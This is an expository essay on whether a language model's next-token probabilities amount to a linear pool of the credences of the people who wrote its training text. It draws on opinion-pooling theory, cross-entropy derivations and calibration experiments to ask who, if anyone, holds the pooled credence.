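# Language Model Probabilities as Pooled Opinion, and Whether Anyone Holds the Pooled Credence

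## What does it mean to call a model's probabilities pooled opinion?

A language model is a computer program that gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It learns to do this from text written by a very large number of people. Those people disagree, so to predict them all the model must divide its probabilities among the different things they would write. For this reason some researchers describe a model's probabilities as a weighted average of the probabilities of the people who wrote its training text. Statisticians call this kind of average a linear opinion pool. The theory of such pools dates from 1961 and mostly concerns committees and panels of experts.

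If a model's probabilities are pooled opinion, then the 60% it puts on one answer to a factual question is something like the average opinion of the people who wrote its training text. An opinion usually belongs to somebody, but it is not obvious who holds this one. Most of the writers have opinions that differ from the average, and they never agreed on a common view. People also dispute whether a model has opinions at all.

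### Next-token distributions

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", it turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation, in which the numbers for each token come to reflect the tokens around it. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. If token k has the score xₖ, its probability is

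pₖ = exp(xₖ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The full set of these probabilities is the next-token distribution. For the Australian prompt, a rather weak model might produce the following (the figures are invented):

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.54 |
| Sydney | 0.36 |
| a | 0.04 |
| not | 0.01 |
| all other tokens together | 0.05 |

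To generate text, the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and calculates a new distribution. The probability of an answer of several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. The model may first draw "David" and then "Fincher", and the probability of the full name is the probability of "David" times the probability of "Fincher" after "David".

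These are probabilities of pieces of text, which do not correspond exactly to answers to the question. The token "a" may lead on to "a planned city in the south-east", which is true of Canberra, so some of the 0.04 arguably belongs with the 0.54. Researchers who want something closer to an opinion usually add a step. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) puts a multiple-choice question to the model, reads off the probability that each answer's letter comes next, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. It calls the result the "model opinion distribution". Rescaling the probabilities of the two cities in the same way gives Canberra 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 0.6.

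Even that number depends on the "temperature", a setting that users can choose. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the same network would give Canberra 0.69 instead of 0.6. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature at which the developers trained the model, typically 1.

Training shows the program a passage, compares its distribution with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the network so that it would have given that token a higher probability. A model that has had no other training is a base model. Developers then usually add post-training, which uses examples of good answers, or rewards for them, to turn the base model into an assistant. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that training on text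 pushes a model towards the actual spread of what people write in a given context, and that nearly all post-training pushes it away again, towards one consistent voice. The claim that a model's probabilities are pooled opinion is therefore primarily a claim about base models.

### Credences

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in that proposition is fairly sure it is true and, if consistent, has a credence of 0.1 that Canberra is not the capital.

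A credence of 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow has to be somebody's. This makes it different from a frequency, such as rain on 30% of the days in a weather station's log, which would be the same even if nobody had ever wondered about the weather. Keeling and Street describe two accounts of credences. On the mentalist account, they are real psychological states that, together with what a person wants, explain what the person does. On the behaviourist account, they summarise a pattern of choices, so someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains has, roughly, a credence of 0.3 in rain. Both accounts require someone to hold the credence, either by being in the psychological state or by making the choices.

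### Ways of pooling

Suppose that three writers have credences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The linear pool gives each person a weight, a number that is at least 0, with all the weights summing to 1. For n people with credences P₁(X), P₂(X) and so on in a proposition X, the pooled value is

P(X) = w₁P₁(X) + w₂P₂(X) + … + wₙPₙ(X)

With equal weights of one third, the three writers' pool is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.6. Only one of the three holds that credence, and only by coincidence. If the most confident writer drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the pool falls to 0.5, but the writer who was already at 0.6 has no reason to move, so nobody holds the pooled credence. Unequal weights can also produce a credence that nobody holds. With the original credences, putting half the weight on the most confident writer and a quarter on each of the others gives 0.675.

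*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) starts from a similar case, in which three epidemiologists are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. Weighting them equally gives a pooled credence of 50%, which none of them holds. If the third epidemiologist gets half the weight of each colleague for not doing research directly on polio, the pooled credence drops to 46%.

The same formula also describes a process in which no opinions are averaged. Suppose a publisher picks one of the three writers by lot and asks for a sentence naming the capital, and each writer names Canberra with a probability equal to his or her credence. The chance that the sentence names Canberra is again 0.6. Statisticians call a distribution that arises in this way a mixture. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) compares the linear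 pool to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one member and that member's belief decides. The formula applies to language models as a mixture, because nobody collects credences during their training. This application assumes that people write claims in proportion to how strongly they believe them, which real writers may well not do.

Two other pools are common. The logarithmic pool, also called the geometric pool, raises each person's probability for an outcome to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to 1. The multiplicative pool multiplies the unweighted probabilities and rescales in the same way. For the three writers, the logarithmic pool with equal weights gives 0.64 and the multiplicative pool gives 0.85. The multiplicative figure is higher because multiplying treats each opinion as new evidence,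 so 0.9 and 0.6 strengthen each other. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, think this is appropriate when each member of a group has private information that the others lack. They hold that no rule is best for every purpose, and much of the theory concerns which desirable properties each rule fails to satisfy.

### From committees to language models

Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to the statistician Stone in 1961, "or even Laplace". Stone considered a group that has to make a decision together, whose members agree on how good or bad each outcome would be but not on how probable the outcomes are. He proposed averaging their probabilities with chosen weights and taking the decision that looks best by the average. Equal weights make the procedure democratic. In 1974 DeGroot added an account of how the members might come to agree. Each member replaces their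 opinion with a weighted average of everybody's, and they repeat this until the opinions settle. If the three writers did this and gave every opinion a weight of one third, all of them would be at 0.6 after one round.

The idea that a language model contains many writers has a separate history. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a "chameleon" that can take the shape of many different agents. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, generalized the comparison. It describes a model trained to predict text as a simulator, distinct from the characters with beliefs and goals that it simulates in its output. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gave a statistical version. It imagines an encyclopedia in which each article has a single author and the authors hold conflicting beliefs, and it treats the whole encyclopedia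 as a sample from a mixture of authors.

Kang and colleagues apply the same idea to conversation. They write the distribution of what people say next as a sum over possible speakers, each with particular moods, beliefs and goals, and weight each speaker by their probability given the conversation so far. This has the form of a linear pool, except that the weights change with the context. Lee and colleagues explicitly link language models to the older literature on groups. They treat each author in the training data as an agent with its own probability distribution, and take the linear and logarithmic pools from that literature as possible ways to combine these distributions.

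### Who might hold the pooled credence

Whether a model's probability is an average of its writers' opinions is a separate question from whether it is anybody's credence. The first depends on how training works and on how people come to write what they write. The epidemiologists' 0.5 is an average by construction, but it is no one's degree of belief until someone adopts it. A model could also have beliefs without averaging its writers' opinions. Kang and colleagues say that post-trained models no longer have a simple description as mixtures of human speakers, but a post-trained assistant might seem a better candidate for having beliefs because it gives steady answers. Showing that a model's probabilities match the proportions in its training text therefore doesn't show that the model believes anything. If models were proved to have no beliefs, their probabilities would be no worse as a summary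 of what people think.

There are four candidates for the holder: each of the writers, the writers as a group, the model, and nobody.

Whether each writer holds the pooled credence depends on what pooling is for. Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise from a consensus. In a compromise, the members keep their own opinions and use the pooled one only when they speak or act for the group. In a consensus, every member adopts the pooled opinion as their own credence, as happens at the end of DeGroot's procedure.

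The writers as a group could hold a credence that no individual writer holds, if groups can have beliefs. This sounds less odd for a company's board or a trade union's executive committee than for a crowd. Some philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, argue that such a body can be an agent, with beliefs and aims on which it acts. Elkin and Pettigrew stay neutral on that, but they point out that the answer can matter. If a company's product injures people, the board's liability may depend on how probable the board thought the injury was. Pooling the directors' credences is one way to determine that probability.

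Many researchers seem to treat the model as the holder of the credence when they report how "confident" it is. One common method is to give the model a statement, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of the token "True" as the model's credence in the statement. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who write in this way generally mean it literally. They think it is plausible that models have credences, but that the evidence so far does not settle the question. There is also some doubt about what "the model" refers to. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), training on text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related view, in which post-training shapes the assistant out of fragments of many speakers. If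 something like this is right, a user who asks an assistant how sure it is gets an answer from a character, and the network that produces the character may not share its credence.

The remaining possibility is that nobody holds the pooled credence. Elkin and Pettigrew mention pools whose only purpose is to tell a third party, such as a policymaker, roughly where the members of a group stand. Such a summary can be accurate and useful without being anyone's belief. Andreas similarly sees no reason to expect a model as a whole to have a belief about any given proposition if the people who wrote its training text had incompatible beliefs. On this view, the only beliefs are those of the individual agents the model represents in a particular context.

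## Are next-token probabilities an average of what writers believe?

An ideal base model's next-token probabilities are provably an average of its writers' probabilities of writing each word next. A writer's probability of writing a word can be very different from how strongly they believe the resulting claim, so inferring credences from text requires further assumptions, most of which real writers violate.

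### From predicting text to averaging writers

Training adjusts a model to minimize its average cross-entropy loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is therefore close to zero when that probability was near 1, and it grows as the probability approaches 0.

Suppose that the words "The capital of Australia is" occur 100 times in the training text, with "Canberra" coming next 60 times and "Sydney" 40 times. If the model gives Canberra a probability of q and Sydney the rest, its average loss at this point is

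L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is 0.98 at q = 0.9, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.67 at q = 0.6. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), and the only solution is q = 0.6. The result holds for any number of possible tokens. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's. The model cannot change the entropy, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the text. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) states that, at convergence, the probability of a token should equal its share of all the tokens that follow the same words in the training text.

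Now suppose that each document has one writer, and that writer i wrote a share πᵢ of the documents. Let Pᵢ(x) be the probability that writer i begins with the text x, and Pᵢ(y | x) the probability that the same writer continues with the token y. The training text then contains x followed by y with probability Σᵢ πᵢPᵢ(x)Pᵢ(y | x). Dividing by the total probability of x gives

P(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x)Pᵢ(y | x), where wᵢ(x) = πᵢPᵢ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼPⱼ(x)

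The weights wᵢ(x) are never negative and sum to 1, so this is a linear pool. As in Kang and colleagues' formula for conversation, each weight is the probability that writer i is the author, given the text so far. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives an equation of the same form with hidden concepts in place of writers. The derivation doesn't assume that the network stores anything about individual writers. Any program that predicted the text perfectly would produce these outputs.

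*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in the simplest case, the model that minimises the loss is the plain average of k experts, each with weight 1/k. The proof assumes that a randomly chosen expert answers each question, that all the experts face the same questions, and that the learner has unlimited data and can represent any function. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows the weights to depend on the question, since a lawyer is more likely than a cryptographer to write about law.

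Abreu and colleagues also ran a test that bears on the derivation. They invented many facts about fictional people and places and simulated many experts, each with the same share of the facts right and random errors in the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by these experts. When they sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, it was right about as often as a single expert, as expected if its probabilities average what the experts write. If each expert has 20% of the facts right, about 20% of what the experts write about a typical fact is correct, so the model should give the correct answer a probability of about 0.2.

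### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Andreas built a small version of the encyclopedia with conflicting authors, using equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed a different set, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. All wrote only what they believed. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with nothing to identify the author's type, and trained a language model on them. The model was an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time.

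Of the articles the trained model generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author. These shares are close to the original thirds. The slight excess of O-type articles may come from errors, because an otherwise A-type article counts as O-type if it expresses one B-type belief.

Andreas then looked for the author's type inside the network. A linear classifier reading the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type in 98% of new articles. The state also affected the text that followed. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. The model had learned to continue an article in the manner of one author, while its articles as a whole reproduced the mix of authors.

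Even in this simple setting, the probability that a proposition comes next is not a credence. If an A-type author is certain of 50 propositions and is equally likely to write any of them next, each has a probability of only 0.02. To get something like a credence, one has to compare the probabilities of different answers to the same question, such as "elephants are small" and "elephants are not small". The beliefs of Andreas's authors are also unusually easy to infer from their text, since they accept or reject each proposition outright and never write anything they don't believe.

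### How closely real models match their text

Real networks have limited data and limited capacity, so they match their training text only roughly. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured this mismatch in small models. The training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution the same probability as all possible wrong solutions combined.

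When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models assigned the correct solution a probability of 59.0%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, it assigned 48.8%, slightly below half mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The smallest model assigned the correct solution only 18.6% against random errors, partly because it spread probability over solutions that appeared nowhere in its training text. In another experiment, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct answer's share fell from about 55% to about 43% when the models could learn which wrong answer to expect. Krestnikov had suspected that training favours whatever is easier to compress, but the two experiments designed to show this measured something else. Whatever the cause, the better models departed from simple averaging by several percentage points, in both directions.

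A model can be unsure about things on which its writers agree, which is a bigger problem for the reading. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. They prove that, even with error-free training text, a base model that fits the text well should make mistakes on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The share of these facts it gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appears only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, it should get at least about 20% wrong.

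Nobody in this example disagrees about the date. The model spreads its probability over several dates because it has too little data to determine which one people write. A probability of 0.6 therefore doesn't show by itself whether 60% of writers gave an answer or nearly all of them did and the model has only partly learned it.

The match also gets worse as a model writes more. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains that a model in training adds only one token to real text, whereas a model generating text continues its own output, so its errors accumulate. The averaging claim is therefore most likely to hold for the first token after text a person wrote.

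### What people write and what they believe

Suppose 100 writers each have a credence of 0.7 that the capital of Australia is Canberra and 0.3 that it is Sydney. Each writes one sentence naming the capital and picks the city they think is more likely, so all 100 sentences name Canberra. A model trained on these sentences that matched them perfectly would give Canberra a probability of 1, although the writers' average credence is 0.7.

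The sentences would be identical if every writer had a credence of 0.51, or of 0.99, so no training method could recover the 0.7 from them. Most of the sentences can even name an answer whose average credence is below 0.5. If 60 of the writers have a credence of 0.55 in Canberra and the other 40 have a credence of 0.05, 60% of the sentences name Canberra, but the average credence is 0.35.

Writers can hedge, and "probably Canberra" carries some information about credence that "Canberra" lacks. But a hedge is just another word in the next-token distribution. If all 100 writers wrote "probably Canberra", the model would give "probably" a probability of 1, and then do the same for "Canberra".

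The text would reflect the average credence if each writer chose a city at random in proportion to their credence in it, so that about 70 of the 100 named Canberra. Psychologists call this probability matching. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* (Wozny, Beierholm and Shams, 2010) illustrates it with a light that is green 70% of the time and blue 30% of the time. Someone who always guesses green is right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses green on 70% of trials is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

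People do sometimes match probabilities, even though doing so makes them less accurate. Wozny and colleagues had people locate a flash and a burst of noise that might or might not come from the same place. Their answers depended on whether they thought the two had one source. Of the 110 people whose strategy the researchers could identify with confidence, 82 seemed to choose between one source and two in proportion to the probability of each. *One and Done?* (2014) describes a wider pattern in which people appear to decide using one or a few samples from a probability distribution. But Murray, Patel and Yee found in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* (2015) that practised observers answered repeated trials more consistently than matching predicts.

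These are quick judgements about sights and sounds. Someone writing about Australia has time to think, can look things up and probably wants to be right, so writers seem more likely to name the city they consider most probable than to name each city in proportion to their credence in it.

Writers also leave out what everybody knows. This tendency, known as reporting bias, can distort the text even when everyone is honest and agrees. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books. In the same collection, a colour word came before about 6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and about 20% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as cars.

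To see whether language models inherit the bias, Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They compared the answers with the colours that GPT-2 and similar models predicted after phrases such as "Most bananas are". The models' predictions correlated more strongly with the colours in text than with the workers' answers. These models are very small by current standards, and larger models can learn from more text of other kinds, but more text of the same kind has the same gaps. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, observing that "people murder" is more common in writing than "people breathe". Their own experiments concern models that handle both images and text. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images, described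 where things were in relation to each other. Larger models and more captions did not by default lead to an understanding of these relations, but asking people specifically to describe them did help.

Fiction and lies show more directly that people write things they don't believe. A novelist can make Sydney the capital of Australia for the sake of a plot, and a seller can praise a product they think is useless. Andreas's model of real text allows for this because a person's beliefs and desires together produce an intention to communicate, which then produces the words. A language model is trained only on the words. Andreas adds that some text comes from automated processes with no intention behind it, so there is no belief to average. Other false statements are sincere mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that base models reproduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories from their training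 text, and many people who write such things presumably believe them.

Prolific writers and copied text get more weight. If 99 people each write once that the capital is Canberra, and one enthusiast writes 101 times that it is Sydney, then 99% of the writers favor Canberra, but it appears in only 49.5% of the sentences. A news story that 500 websites copy counts 500 times unless the developers remove the duplicates. The shares πᵢ in the derivation are shares of documents, and no step in training adjusts them to count each person equally.

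### Three distributions that experimenters confuse

Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that researchers often confuse three distributions over the same answers. Their main example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. The 0.8 in the table is invented, but Wagner and Abend say that language models commonly have a strong bias towards "heads".

| Distribution | What it describes | Probability of "heads" |
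|---|---|---|
| Completion | What people write after such a text | 0.8 |
| Response | The answer most likely to be correct | 1 |
| Event | What the coin does | 0.6 |

Training on text pushes a model towards the completion distribution. Post-training with rewards pushes it towards the response distribution, because developers reward single answers, and a model earns the most reward by giving the best answer every time. A base model can also learn the response distribution if its text consists of people's best guesses, as in the case of the 100 writers. The average credence is a different quantity from the completion distribution, the response distribution and the event probability, though it equals the event probability if everyone knows how the coin behaves.

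Wagner and Abend apply the distinction to several published experiments. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the word a model puts after "The keys to the cabinet" with its answer when asked which word is most likely to follow. Wagner and Abend reject Hu and Levy's claim that a perfect model should give the same probabilities both times. If "are" follows in 80% of cases, the model should give it a probability of 0.8 when completing the sentence, but the best answer to the question is always "are", so a gap between the two probabilities is not a defect in the model.

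Wagner and Abend make a similar objection to Yona and colleagues (2024), who treated the probability of a model's answer as its real confidence and criticised models for hedging too much or too little relative to it. A model asked for someone's date of birth may do best to give the same date every time, even when that date is quite likely to be wrong. The answer's high probability then reflects a policy of giving the best guess. They also criticise Baan and colleagues (2022) for treating the share of human annotators who choose a label as the probability that the label is correct. Wagner and Abend cite a survey in which about 10% of American adults said the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced this share would deny that the Earth is round in about one conversation in ten, and 10% would still be a bad estimate of the probability that it is flat.

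Wagner and Abend count the overconfidence that researchers commonly find in token probabilities as evidence for their view. This evidence is fairly weak, because models would also look overconfident if post-training made their probabilities less accurate. But they don't need it for their main point, which is that an experimenter has to say which distribution a model should match before calling a mismatch an error.

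Reading opinions off a model requires the same care. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that token probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than people's survey answers. Writers who always give their best guess could produce this pattern, and so could post-training. Reading a credence off the probability of "True" or "yes" doesn't avoid the problem because, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) stresses, a model's probabilities concern the next token, not strength of belief. If the 100 writers all answered "yes" when asked whether Canberra is the capital, the probability of "yes" would again be 1. Keeling and Street go further and suggest that, even if language models have credences, the usual experimental methods may fail to detect them.

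Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state probabilities in words or numbers. A writer who has a credence of 0.7 that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and who wants to be accurate, has a reason to write "Canberra" when asked for the capital but "70%" when asked for a probability. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* uses this method for surveys because earlier work found that stated distributions performed better than token probabilities. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that the stated numbers are often poorly calibrated, so claims given a probability of 70% may not be true 70% of the time.

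### When the two averages agree

Let aᵢ be the probability that writer i gives a certain answer, and cᵢ the writer's credence in that answer. Let wᵢ be the writer's weight in the text, as before, and vᵢ the weight that the writer should have in the average credence, for example 1/n if n people count equally. The share of the text that gives the answer is T = Σ wᵢaᵢ, and the average credence is C = Σ vᵢcᵢ. The difference between them is

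T − C = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − cᵢ) + Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)cᵢ

The part with aᵢ − cᵢ measures how far people's assertions depart from their credences, and the part with wᵢ − vᵢ measures how far the text over-represents some people. Suppose 60 people have a credence of 0.7 in Canberra and write one sentence each, while 40 people have a credence of 0.3 and write three sentences each. Everyone names the city they think is likelier. Canberra appears in 60 of 180 sentences, or 33%, although the equally weighted average credence is 0.54. Each part of the formula accounts for about half of the gap.

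A token probability is guaranteed to equal the average credence if the model reproduces the text distribution for that prompt, the token stands for exactly one answer, every writer gives each answer with a probability equal to their credence in it, and every writer has the intended weight. Wagner and Abend give two related conditions for recovering the probability of an event, correct beliefs and faithful reporting. Beliefs need not be correct here, because mistaken credences can still be averaged. Even if some of the four conditions fail, the two values could still be equal by chance if the errors cancelled out.

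The share of text that gives an answer is unlikely to match the writers' average credence in it exactly, but it can come close when people are confident and disagree. If 60 people have a credence of 0.95 in an answer, the other 40 have a credence of 0.05, and each writes their preferred answer once, the text share is 0.60 and the average credence is 0.59. Treating text shares as average credences is therefore most accurate for questions that divide confident people, such as whether there is a god. It is least accurate when everyone leans slightly the same way, as people might before a close election, because nearly all of them may then write the same prediction.

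## What follows if the probabilities are a linear pool?

Some theorems about linear pools hold for any weighted average of probabilities, so they apply to an ideal base model's next-token distribution. Others require assumptions about the people in the pool, such as that they have shared their information or accept the weights. The people who wrote the training text mostly don't meet these assumptions.

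### Two axioms that only linear pools satisfy

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that linear pools are the only pooling rules that meet two conditions, provided there are more than two possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be. If the only open question is whether the capital of Australia is Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne, there are three possible worlds.

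Dietrich and List call the conditions eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Eventwise independence means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities of that event. For example, a panel's probability of snow may depend on how likely each member thinks snow is, but not on what they think about hail. Unanimity preservation means that if all the members agree on the probability of every event, the pool has those same probabilities.

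The conditions are more restrictive than they sound, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events have to add up. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the members' credences in Canberra and y₁, …, yₙ their credences in Sydney. Member i's credence in "Canberra or Sydney" is then xᵢ + yᵢ. If D is the formula that turns the members' credences in an event into a pooled probability, it has to satisfy

D(x₁ + y₁, …, xₙ + yₙ) = D(x₁, …, xₙ) + D(y₁, …, yₙ)

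The only formulas that do this without ever producing a negative probability are weighted sums, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with no negative weights. Unanimity preservation requires the pool to give an event a probability of 1 if everyone does, so the weights must sum to 1. The two conditions together also rule out using a different formula for each event.

The logarithmic pool also meets both conditions when there are only two worlds, because a credence in one fixes the credence in the other, but it does not meet both with three cities. Suppose two writers each give Canberra 0.5, but one gives Sydney 0.4 and Melbourne 0.1 while the other gives Sydney 0.1 and Melbourne 0.4. The equally weighted logarithmic pool gives Canberra 0.56. If the writers had also agreed about Sydney and Melbourne, it would have given Canberra 0.5.

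Under eventwise independence, nobody can manipulate a committee's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. Dietrich and List find the condition less plausible for artificial events such as "snow or wind", where it seems sensible to consider the members' opinions on snow and on wind. The original theorem covers every such combination. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* extends it to other sets of events and finds that the pooled probability may be a non-linear function of the members' probabilities for some of those sets.

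An ideal base model meets both conditions at any fixed prompt. Its probability for "Canberra" depends only on how likely each writer is to write "Canberra" at that point, and if all the writers have the same probabilities, the model reproduces them. The protection against manipulation does not cover changes to the prompt. Adding a fourth city to a multiple-choice question alters the text before the answer, which can change the writers' weights and what each would write.

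### Trusting physicists on physics

The theorem also requires each member to have the same weight for every event. This is awkward because people know more about some subjects than others, but if the weights vary by event, the pooled probabilities of competing explanations can add up to more than 1. Suppose a physicist and a historian disagree about why a wartime bridge collapsed. The physicist gives metal fatigue 0.8, sabotage 0.1 and other causes 0.1. The historian gives metal fatigue 0.1, sabotage 0.8 and other causes 0.1. If the physicist gets 90% of the weight on metal fatigue and the historian gets 90% of the weight on sabotage, the pooled probability of each cause is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and the two add up to 1.46.

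A base model can do some of what the committee cannot, because its weights vary with the prompt. Physicists have more weight after a prompt that reads like a physics paper. But the weights are the same for all continuations of a given prompt, so after "The bridge collapsed because of" the physicist and the historian each have one weight, whatever cause comes next. The weights also depend on who is likely to have written the text rather than on who knows the subject. If amateurs answer most of the physics questions on a forum, they will have most of the weight after a prompt that looks like a post there.

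If the pool's weights vary with the prompt, the probabilities that a model gives after different prompts come from different pools, and the derivation does not guarantee that they are consistent with each other. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this consistency with 160 items, each of which had exactly one correct label out of three. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, whether a given label applied and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to 1. When the researchers read the probabilities from the model's first token, the sum differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation. When the model stated its probabilities in numbers, the average difference was 0.122. Qwen has had post-training, so the experiment does not show how much of the inconsistency comes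 from changes in the pool's weights.

Stronger models do better, at least when they state probabilities after some reasoning. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. For example, a model might give a 0.6 probability that a news source is careful, and a probability that its report is true of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The model should then give the report a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave direct answers that differed from the calculated ones by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on a simpler rule, that "A and B" can't be more probable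 than A alone. They broke it in 0% to 10% of cases in English.

The theory of pooling assumes that the pool is one consistent set of probabilities. A language model's probabilities for the next token after a single prompt meet this assumption. Across prompts, the assumption is at best approximately true, and the good results may come more from the models' reasoning than from any underlying pool.

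### Fair representation and good use of evidence

Dietrich and List distinguish two ways to justify a pooled opinion. The procedural way is to show that it represents the members fairly, and the epistemic way is to show that it reflects their evidence or tracks the truth. They conclude that linear pooling can be justified procedurally but not epistemically, even if more competent members get more weight.

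Dietrich and List's main objection to linear pooling is that members may have different evidence. Suppose two climate experts both start with a credence of 0.5 that greenhouse gases have passed some critical threshold. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that is nine times as likely if the threshold has been passed as if it hasn't, and each moves to 0.9. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would have odds of 81 to 1, or a credence of 0.988. But every weighted average of 0.9 and 0.9 is 0.9. The problem comes from unanimity preservation, which looked like the safer of the two axioms. Dietrich and List also object that the result can depend on whether members learn something before or after they pool.

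Linear pools are also bad at ruling things out because, as Lee and colleagues point out, no member can veto an outcome. If 1% of the weight belongs to people who are certain of a false answer, the pool gives that answer a probability of at least 0.01, however conclusively everybody else can refute it. In a logarithmic pool, any member with positive weight and a credence of 0 would bring the pooled probability to 0.

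An ideal base model has these weaknesses too. If writers with separate evidence would each write the same answer 90% of the time, the model assigns that answer a probability of 0.9, although a reader who combined their evidence might be nearly certain of it.

The procedural justification for averaging mostly doesn't carry over to language models. Averaging represents people fairly only if the weights are fair, and a base model gives more weight to prolific writers. Few people would think a committee fair if it gave one member a hundred votes for having made a hundred speeches. Developers can change the weights by selecting sources, but then they are deciding whose opinions count, and the writers have no say.

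### Pettigrew's accuracy argument

Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, defends linear pooling on grounds that do concern the truth. He holds that a credence in a true proposition is better the closer it is to 1, and a credence in a false one is better the closer it is to 0. One way to measure the inaccuracy of a credence x is the quadratic score, which is (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. Someone whose own credence is p expects x to have an inaccuracy of

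p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

This is lowest when x = p, so people expect their own credence to be more accurate than any other. A measure with this property is strictly proper. Pettigrew's argument has three premises:

1. What makes a group's credences good or bad is their accuracy, on a continuous, strictly proper measure that adds up the inaccuracies of the separate credences.
2. If every member expects one set of credences to be more accurate than another, the one they expect to be less accurate cannot be the group's.
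3. For any set of credences that is not a linear pool of the members' credences, there is a linear pool that every member expects to be more accurate. If a set of credences is a linear pool, no alternative is at least as accurate in every member's expectation.

The third premise is a theorem, and the three premises together imply that a group's credences must be a linear pool of its members' credences.

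In Pettigrew's example, three climate scientists have credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 that the sea will rise by more than 20 cm between 2016 and 2030. Suppose someone says that the group's credence is 0.1. By the formula above, each scientist expects whichever number is closer to their own credence to be more accurate, so all three prefer 0.2 to 0.1. The number 0.2 is a linear pool because it is a weighted average with all the weight on one scientist. The first scientist would not prefer the equally weighted average, 0.37, because 0.2 is closer to 0.1 than to 0.37. The theorem shows only that all three expect some weighted average to be more accurate than the proposed credence, and Pettigrew's argument does not settle which weights are right.

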